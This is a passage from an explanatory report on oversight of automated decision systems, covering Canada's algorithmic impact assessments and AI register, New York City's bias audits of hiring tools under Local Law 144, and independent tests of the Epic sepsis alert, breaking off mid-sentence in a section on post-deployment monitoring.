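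The department chooses the reviewers, although it must look into any conflicts of interest. The guide counts payment for the review as a possible conflict, recommends experts from outside the department, and warns against departments reviewing each other's systems. Reviewers assess the supporting documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs", so they may rely on the department's own tests. Until the 2025 amendments, a department could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of using expert reviewers. The Secretariat had proposed removing that option because a journal was unlikely to examine a system's ethical side as well as its technical side.

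A bigger weakness is that Level I systems need no peer review. If unknown answers put a system at Level I, the department doesn't have to consult an expert who might correct its score. Peer review also takes place before launch, so reviewers can catch a bad assumption or a biased dataset but not a harm that arises only in use.

Monitoring can catch such harms, and the 2023 directive makes it compulsory at every level. Departments must develop ways to monitor a system's outcomes on a schedule, to guard against unintended results, and must publish information on how effective and efficient the system is. But the directive does not specify what to measure, so a department could monitor processing times without learning who had been wrongly refused.

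In 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that departments record clients' complaints, unexpected impacts and every case in which staff overrode the system, and use those records to correct problems. The records would come from people's experience of the system rather than from predictions about it. Records of overrides could be especially useful because an officer who overrides a system has usually noticed a particular mistake.

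### How many systems have a published assessment

All these checks depend on departments completing the form, and compliance was poor at the start. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a report in the Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, that departments had submitted only one assessment by then, which came from the Treasury Board itself.

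Departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, according to *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024). Nearly half were for systems at the immigration department. Others have followed, including one released in August 2025 for facial recognition in the passport programme (Government of Canada, *Open Government Portal*).

These assessments can be compared with two lists of government systems. Joanna Redden of Western University compiled the first from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. In April 2024 it had 303 automated tools, 95% of them used by federal agencies, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. Das and colleagues cite a finding that only 4% of those tools had a public government assessment. That is about 12 tools, fewer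 than the 22 assessments Kaye counted, perhaps because some assessments cover systems missing from Redden's list.

The second list is the federal government's own AI register, released in November 2025. It contains 409 systems at 42 departments and agencies. Dividing 22 by 409, which gives about 5%, would be a poor way to estimate the form's coverage because the two numbers date from more than a year apart. Also, about 44% of the systems were still in development, and many of the rest, such as translation tools, make no decisions about members of the public.

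Das and colleagues also found that 86% of the systems were designed for government employees. The directive can still cover these systems, because an employee may use one to decide a visa application. Neither list gives the number of systems the directive covers, which would be the right comparison.

A rough calculation still suggests a gap. Of the registered systems, 160 (about 39%) were in production. Setting aside the difference in dates, 22 assessments would be enough only if about one in seven of those systems fell under the directive. That is possible, but the register includes many tools for border control, immigration and benefits, where decisions about individuals are routine. Das and colleagues saw few completed assessments among the entries and concluded that practice fell short of the formal requirement. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, also notes that only some of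 the assessments are on the government's portal, and suggests that the register link to them.

Systems that departments had developed or bought before 24 June 2025 had to comply with the amended directive by 24 June 2026, according to *SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026), a Canadian consultancy's proposal for a compliance framework. Etemad gives no figures on how many departments met the deadline, so it is unclear whether the deadline closed the gap.

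Another of the Secretariat's 2024 proposals may produce better figures. Before launching a system, a department would summarize how the system met the directive's requirements, get a senior official's approval, and send the summary to the Secretariat, which would publish an annual overview. Some version of the proposal probably took effect, because the May 2026 page on the form refers to a reporting duty with the same section number.

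### What the AI register leaves out

A published assessment matters more when there is little other public information about a system. Das and colleagues read all 409 register entries to see how they described the technology, the procedures around it and the judgement of the staff who use it. Most entries covered what the software could do and how much time it should save, but they rarely explained how staff learned to use it, how staff should recognise its mistakes, or how uncertain its results were. Almost a quarter (24.4%) did not specify what data the system used.

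The border agency's SSAName3, for example, flags travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 government collections of personal data, more than any other system in the register, yet its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags. A traveller's lawyer could not tell from the entry whether an officer may ignore a flag or whether it automatically leads to further checks.

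Some systems may be missing from the register. Das and colleagues looked for Chinook, the much-criticized software that the immigration department uses to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. They found no entry under that name, but they accept that the department may have listed it under another. The register covers only 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies, though some of the others may have no AI to report.

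Das and colleagues analysed only descriptions of the systems, not how the systems performed or whom they affected. One researcher did the initial coding and the others discussed and revised it, but they did not calculate how often independent readers would have agreed. The government presents the register as an early version, which it assembled from existing sources to get feedback.

Those sources included the published assessments, so the register isn't a fully independent check on them. A system without an assessment had one fewer way to get into the register. Redden's list is more independent because it came from outside the government.

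The questionnaire covers several matters that the register entries leave out, including audit trails, the reasons the system gives for its results and how people can challenge a decision. Outsiders could therefore learn much more about a system like SSAName3 from a completed form than from the register, provided the answers were careful.

### What immigration lawyers learned from the forms

The best argument for the questionnaire is that it informs people who had no part in filling it in. Kaye, of the World Privacy Forum, a research group, interviewed William Tao, an immigration and refugee lawyer in British Columbia. For Tao, the immigration department's assessments are the main public source of information about the automated systems that affect his clients' cases. Those systems can influence whether people are allowed to work in Canada or have to live apart from their spouses or children.

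Tao had criticised the assessment process but was surprised by an early 2024 release about a tool that sorts applications to an international youth work programme. The department had attached its analysis of how the tool might affect people of different genders, ages and backgrounds. Tao and other lawyers had asked for such analyses before, with little success, and Tao called the publication "unheard of in terms of public disclosure". They learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants.

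The department already knew which factors its tool used, but the lawyers were better placed to see what those factors could mean for an applicant. They needed the attached analysis to learn about country of origin, because a low score would not have revealed it. The benefit therefore depended on how much the department chose to publish with the form. The practice may be spreading, since the portal's entry for the passport system has tags for both this kind of analysis and a peer review.

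Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials in charge of the process, told Kaye that the forms have also improved, though their quality still varies. IT staff often completed the early ones, and he doubted that they had the background to judge effects on human rights. He said the forms tend to be better when lawyers and experts in the field take part, or when a department works with his team, which is optional. Deshaies has an interest in the form's success, but he was frank about its weaknesses.

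None of this shows that the questionnaire detected a harm. Sorting applicants by country of origin may be unfair, but Kaye does not report that anyone proved it wronged a particular applicant or that a court ruled on the tool. Das and colleagues describe no harm that an assessment revealed, and the Secretariat's 2024 review, which argued for strengthening the form, cited none.

Outsiders might find it hard to see when the questionnaire has worked. If a team noticed a danger while completing the first form and redesigned the system, the second form, which is the one the department publishes, would describe only the safer version. If the department published both forms, outsiders could see which answers had changed and ask whether the system had changed too.

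## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City requires employers to have an independent auditor measure how their hiring software treats different groups of people, whereas Canadian departments describe their own systems by answering a questionnaire. The city council passed this requirement, Local Law 144, in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An auditor's figures should be harder to slant than answers on a form, but employers still decide whether the law covers their software.

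### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores, ranks or classifies people who apply for a job or a promotion. Under the law and its accompanying rules, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

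The notice has to explain how to ask for an alternative process, but the rules state that employers don't have to provide one. The law firm DLA Piper nevertheless describes this provision as a right to "opt out" in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Auditors must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. They can still take a fee from the company they audit, and the city doesn't approve or license them.

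The audit consists mainly of two calculations. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that the tool moves forward, so if 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, their selection rate is 40%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 50% of men and 40% of women move forward, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and doesn't settle whether an employer has broken discrimination law.

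Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This measure can miss a large disparity if the employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 16 men and 4 women, women are interviewed at a quarter of the men's rate.

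Auditors have to calculate the ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age, disability or pregnancy. They may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they report its size and rate. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) object that this can remove the people most at risk. By their figures, women of two or more races who are not Hispanic make up 1.83% of New York's population, so an auditor could leave them out if applicants mirrored the city. But ratios for small groups are unreliable, so including them would also produce false alarms. Both researchers work for Eticas, which sells bias audits.

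The law's biggest omission is that it sets no passing mark and doesn't require employers to act on a disparity. In one of the city's worked examples, an invented tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median, an impact ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that table and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. It might be breaking other laws against discrimination, which the city's Commission on Human Rights enforces, and a rejected applicant could use the published ratio as evidence. That legal risk may be the strongest pressure Local Law 144 puts on employers to fix a biased tool, but it also gives them a reason not to publish.

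The fines could in principle outweigh that reason. Each day of using a tool without a valid audit is a separate violation, with a maximum of $500 for the first and $1,500 for each later one. A full year would cost up to

$500 + 364 × $1,500 = $546,500.

The sum matters only if somebody notices the violation.

### How pooled data can hide bias

Vendors sell the same tool to many employers, and an auditor may combine those employers' records. Suppose two employers use the same tool, and each has 100 male and 100 female applicants.

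| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 for women |
| Employer B | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.33 for men |
| Together | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.00 |

If women do badly at employer A and men do badly at employer B, the combined figures can look even. The same software can produce different results at the two employers because employers set their own cut-off scores, hire for different jobs and attract different applicants.

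Opposite biases will rarely cancel out so neatly, and dilution is probably more common. If an auditor combines employer A with a large employer that selects 400 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, the totals are 450 of 1,100 men and 430 of 1,100 women. The impact ratio is then 430 ÷ 450 ≈ 0.96, which hides most of the disparity at employer A.

Pooling data from several employers can also produce a disparity that exists at none of them. For example, if one employer selects half of its 90 male and 10 female applicants, and another selects a tenth of its 10 male and 90 female applicants, each selects men and women at the same rate. Together they select 46 of 100 men and 14 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.30.

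The city's rules let an employer rely on a pooled audit if it gave the auditor data from its own use of the tool, or if it has never used the tool and so has no data to give. The rules set no minimum for the share of pooled data that must come from the employer itself, and the employers in the pool don't have to be hiring for similar jobs. Employer A could therefore lawfully publish the ratio of 1.00. Its auditor would have the records that show 0.60 but would not have to publish that figure.

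An auditor who finds too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit may use test data instead. The city has not defined statistical significance or set a standard for test data.

### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

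Only 18 of the 391 employers, or about 5%, posted a report, but this isn't a compliance rate because nobody outside the companies knows how many of them had to post one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing report could mean that an employer is breaking the law or that the law doesn't apply to it. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) come close to treating the figure as a compliance rate when they write that only 5% of employers posted "required reports".

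The uncertainty comes mainly from the city's definition of a covered tool. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives 40% of the weight to a software score and 30% each to a work sample and an interview needs an audit. If it cuts the software's share to 30% and raises the interview's to 40%, it no longer needs one, even though the software still scores the same people. Only the employer knows the weights, and it may never have written them down.

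There can be other lawful explanations for a missing audit report. The law doesn't cover software that searches for potential candidates who haven't applied, or jobs with no connection to an office or employment agency in the city. Some employers stopped using the tools after the law took effect, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Investigators can also overlook a report, since employers put them in different parts of their websites.

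Some employers that posted no audit report probably broke Local Law 144. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers reasoned that employers were more likely to post good results than bad ones, because a company's lawyers might consider breaking the law less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit. This is plausible, but the study couldn't observe how often employers withheld reports for that reason.

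Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that the law places duties only on employers, and that software vendors can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. It is also unclear what counts as "the tool" when an employer combines one company's résumé reader with another's ranking software. Each part could pass an audit even though the combination is biased.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends that employers register an audit with the city before they use a tool, and that the city publish all the audits in one place. This would save researchers a lot of searching, but it wouldn't reach employers that had decided the law didn't cover their tools. To reach them, the city could require every large employer to file a statement saying whether it uses such tools. Failing to file would then be a violation, and investigators could check whether a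 statement was false.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. The reports covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, but not all such software makes decisions covered by the law.

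The audits did find disparities. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

The earlier study, by Wright and colleagues, looks more favourable because 96% of its 386 ratios were above 0.8. Both figures can be right, because one counts ratios and the other counts audits. If an audit contains 20 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio is 1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56%. Ratios within an audit aren't really independent, but the calculation shows how easily a long table can include one low ratio, especially for a group with few applicants. A single low ratio therefore justifies a closer look but doesn't prove discrimination.

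Missing data could change many of the results. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits those applicants far outnumbered the rest. Auditors must report how many people they left out for this reason, but they don't have to estimate how leaving them out affects the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how large that effect could be. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and another *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate must lie between

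*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

The city's rules include a hypothetical audit in which the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. The audit leaves out 250 people of unknown race or sex. If race was unknown for all 250, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 27% (170 ÷ 640) to 66% (420 ÷ 640). The lower limit assumes that all 250 were Black and rejected, and the upper limit that all 250 were Black and selected. With the white rate held fixed, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

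On these extreme assumptions, 70% of the real impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed applicants with unknown backgrounds had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants. The second assumption is much more realistic, though people who decline to give their race may differ from those who give it.

Pooling was hard to detect from the reports, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools made by HireVue, a vendor of hiring software, and these reports seemed to include results from the same analyses. That is legal if each company met the conditions for pooling, but a JetBlue applicant who reads such a report may learn very little about how JetBlue uses the tool.

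About 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Such scores contain no information about how the tool treats applicants, so the audit was almost certain to show similar results across groups.

Requiring independent auditors didn't prevent these problems. Even an impartial auditor relies on records supplied by the company under audit, and the law doesn't entitle the auditor to run the software. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should at minimum be able to submit their own test cases to a system and see the results. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators fully re-examine a small random sample of audited systems to discourage companies from supplying false data. This would also discourage careless auditing.

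Even so, the bias audits have an important advantage over the forms in the previous sections. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, so they could reveal disparities that no developer had predicted or wanted to mention, though only by race and sex, and only at employers that chose to publish.

### The state's audit of the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Bre Timko and Dave Schmidt describe the findings in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. DCI also conducted all the audits in which Gerchick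 and colleagues found the repeated results.

The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one instance of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Nobody has fully investigated these potential violations, and several could belong to one company. But the gap is too wide to be explained by disagreement over a few borderline cases. One explanation, based on DLA Piper's account, is that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

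The choice of companies is at least as troubling. The department took its list from publications by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, who had searched for posted audits, so every company on it had published something. The review therefore couldn't have detected an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing, which is the most serious breach of the law and the hardest to see from outside.

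The department was supposed to learn about those employers from complaints, but the complaint system barely worked. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information and complaint line, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The system didn't record most of them as complaints about hiring tools. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

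Applicants would struggle to complain even if every call got through, because the city asks them to include the name and type of the tool. Someone whose employer never sent the required notice is unlikely to know the name, or even that software was involved.

The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers obey the law, though the department relied on it. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025)). She also said that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the job.

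In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, technical advice from the city's technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, and it would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found. The measures it rejected were the ones most likely to find employers that had wrongly decided the law didn't apply to them.

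### Changes in 2026

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It also has more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale. The firm counts algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (The Chief, October 2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

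More staff would remove the department's main excuse for waiting for complaints. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Neither more staff nor the study would change the definition that lets employers decide whether they need an audit.

The city has a similar problem with its own software. City & State (2026) reported in August on the Comptroller's follow-up to a 2023 audit of how the city government manages AI. As of April 2026, the city had only partly carried out the 2023 recommendations. It had set up a steering committee and begun a process for assessing risks, but some assessments were voluntary, and the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used.

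The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report, from March 2026, documented a record number of algorithmic tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). A higher count could mean that agencies are reporting more fully or that they are using more AI. To find out which, someone would have to compile a list without relying on the agencies, as Redden did for the Canadian government.

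## The Epic sepsis alert: the maker's figures and the hospitals' measurements

Auditors who test hiring software in New York depend on records that employers and vendors choose to supply. A hospital that buys prediction software is in a better position, because it can compare the predictions with its own records of which patients fell ill. Researchers at several hospitals have done this for the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert used at hundreds of American hospitals. The first version was much less accurate than its maker's information sheet had suggested.

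In sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection makes organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, according to a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) figure cited in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article for the University of Michigan's medical centre. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't be sure a patient has sepsis while it is developing.

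Epic Systems sells software that many hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released a model that uses those records to calculate a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 for each patient, several times an hour. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold. The hospital sets the threshold, and Epic suggests a value between 5 and 8, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

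### Three measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the alert goes off. Positive predictive value is the share of patients with an alert who have sepsis or later develop it. A hospital can raise sensitivity by lowering the alert's threshold, but staff will then get more false alarms and may start to ignore the alerts.

The area under the curve measures how well the scores rank patients, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

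### 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They used records from 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. They measured an area under the curve of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's information sheet.

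Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%. With the threshold at 6, the alert missed 1,709 of those cases (67%), although it went off in 6,971 stays. For every 1,000 stays, that means:

- 66 patients had sepsis
- the alert went off for 22 of them and missed the other 44
- it also went off for 159 patients who did not have sepsis

The sensitivity was therefore 33% and the positive predictive value 12%. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. News reports sometimes confused the measures. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* took the area of 0.63 to mean that the model identified patients at risk 63% of the time, almost twice its real sensitivity.

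Doctors had already given prompt antibiotics to most of the patients the alert caught. Only 183 stays, about 5 in every 1,000, involved an alert for a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. That is 38 patients with an alert for each patient it might have helped (6,971 divided by 183). A hospital could reasonably accept that ratio if each check took a minute, but probably not if each required a doctor to come to the bedside and order tests.

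Doctors may have caught some of the cases that the alert missed. The study measured the alert's accuracy, and it doesn't show that anyone died because staff relied on the alert and it didn't go off. It does show that the alert gave hospitals less reliable warning than the information sheet implied.

### How both sets of figures could be honest

Singh told Malcom that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, but billing practices vary between hospitals and even departments. The Michigan researchers counted a case if it met the CDC's surveillance criteria, or if it had a diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other.

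The timing probably mattered more. Epic counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could therefore raise the patient's score, and that could count as a correct prediction even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

Kamran and colleagues measured how much this matters by calculating the model's accuracy three times on 77,582 stays at the same medical centre, 3,766 of them with sepsis. Each calculation used a different cut-off for the scores included.

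| Scores included | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign that doctors were treating or testing for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model at the same hospital can therefore look better than Epic's own figures or slightly worse than a coin toss. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. Many of the model's apparent successes came after such an order, when an alert could add little to what the doctors already suspected.

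The 0.47 figure may slightly understate the model's accuracy. Kamran and colleagues counted an order for a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors had recognised sepsis, though a doctor may order either on a faint suspicion. They also acknowledge that ending the record at that point leaves the model with less data. But the alert is meant to warn doctors early, so hospitals most need to know how accurate it is before doctors act.

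The patients differed too. Epic developed and checked the model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations, which did not include Michigan's medical centre, according to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A later study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals examined why the model did better in some places than in others. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick.

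The information sheet failed at the first of the four steps to detecting a harm. It included an accuracy figure, and nobody has shown that Epic gave it dishonestly. But the figure measured accuracy on billed cases at other hospitals, including some that doctors had already spotted, while a hospital wanted to know how often the alert would warn its own doctors in time. A better sheet would give the accuracy before and after treatment separately, though a hospital still couldn't learn from it how the model would perform on its own patients.

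### Epic's defence

Epic told Jercich that the Michigan researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration, with a low threshold and without the tuning that should come before real use. The company said a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms.

This is a fair point about false alarms, but it doesn't explain the missed cases. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's suggested range, and the Michigan hospital used it for its own alerts. At that threshold, the alert already missed two thirds of cases. A higher threshold would have missed more and left the area under the curve unchanged. Another study, which EHRIntelligence quotes, found that higher thresholds reduced false alarms but missed too many patients and made late detection worse.

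Epic also argued that the alert would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The researchers had concluded from the same 183 patients that the alert added little to what doctors were already doing. Both sides accept the number but disagree about whether finding those patients justifies the other alerts.

The company's better argument is that patients can benefit from an inaccurate alert. In 2021 it cited a study of 11,500 patients in which the system was associated with 4% lower mortality from sepsis (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*). In 2024 a spokesperson cited research in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% and patients got antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner (Becker's, *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). The hospitals studied had built their own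 procedures around the alert. As with the surgical checklist in Scotland, it is hard to separate the benefit of the tool from that of the effort around it.

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) measured both accuracy and outcomes for a different vendor's model, used for children in two emergency departments. An alert prompted nurses to have the team meet about the child. The model was less accurate than the vendor had reported, but after the departments introduced the alert, children with sepsis received their first dose of fluids 16.7 minutes sooner on average. They also received their first antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

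Deaths within 30 days fell from 45 of 741 children with sepsis (6.1%) to 52 of 1,114 (4.7%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study compared two periods, so other changes in the departments may also have contributed. An accuracy test alone would not have shown the faster treatment, and a hospital that relied on the vendor's figures would have overestimated the predictions' accuracy.

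### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients before switching it on. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits, including emergency department visits, at four American health systems that had all made this adjustment. Both versions ran at the same time, but staff saw only the new version's alerts.

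The new version did better everywhere, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own tests of the new version at three sites had given 0.83 to 0.86. This time the maker's figures were close to what outsiders found, so a developer's figures can be sound if it measures the right thing. The old version reached 0.84 at one health system, so the figures in the first information sheet were not out of reach for every hospital.

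The average across hospitals would still be a poor guide to how the alert performs at any particular one. The University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At thresholds that catch 60%, the published rates imply that for every 1,000 visits, the alert at Michigan would catch 25 cases, miss 16 and go off for about 165 patients without sepsis. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, it would catch 11, miss 7 and go off for about 40 patients without sepsis.

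Wong and colleagues excluded from these counts anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the new version can't produce reliable scores in that hour without one. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. Counting these cases as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42% (0.60 × 0.70). Some of those patients may have been so obviously ill on arrival that an alert would have made no difference.

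The definition of sepsis counted a patient as a case only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. It therefore left out patients whose sepsis doctors overlooked entirely, for whom an alert would have been most valuable. Alerts can also raise the number of recorded cases by prompting doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

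The results also depend on whether a study evaluates the alert per patient or per score. Most studies take each patient's highest score at any time before sepsis begins. A patient who stays for two weeks has hundreds of scores, and a single high one on the second day counts as a success even if sepsis begins on the twelfth. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 hospital stays both ways. The new version had an area under the curve of 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when every score was judged separately. The positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%.

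Wong and colleagues saw a smaller drop when they counted individual scores, so Tuttle's result may not hold everywhere. But in Wong's study, staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce interruptions but wouldn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

A review by researchers at Northwell Health, a health system in New York, combined 22 studies of five Epic prediction tools, with 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Only some of this evidence concerns the sepsis model, whose average area under the curve was 0.65, below the range of uncertainty that Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its older models, and pointed to the four-system study of the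 new one.

That reply is reasonable, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Epic reported that month that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new one.

### Who measures these tools now

Wong and colleagues advise every hospital that installs the new model to test it on its own patients (local validation). If the hospital keeps testing after launch, this becomes a form of field monitoring. Epic told TechTarget that it gives customers similar advice. The testing therefore falls mainly to the hospitals, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them.

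Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, describe current monitoring as "manual, sporadic, and reactive". They propose that hospitals run two kinds of statistical test on a schedule. One looks for changes in the data, such as an influx of older patients or a new type of scanner. The other looks for a drop in the model's performance. If M₀ is the performance before deployment, M₁ the performance now, and τ the largest drop that the hospital is willing to tolerate, the test asks whether the data are strong enough to reject

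M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ.

Checking whether the data have changed takes less work than measuring accuracy, because nobody has to establish which patients had sepsis. Even a count of alerts can be informative. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of alerts before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. But the data can change without making the predictions worse, and the alerts can become less accurate even if their number stays the same.

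A performance test requires confirmed diagnoses, which small hospitals accumulate slowly. Suppose an alert used to catch 60% of sepsis cases and now catches 50%. If the hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and sets τ at zero, it needs roughly

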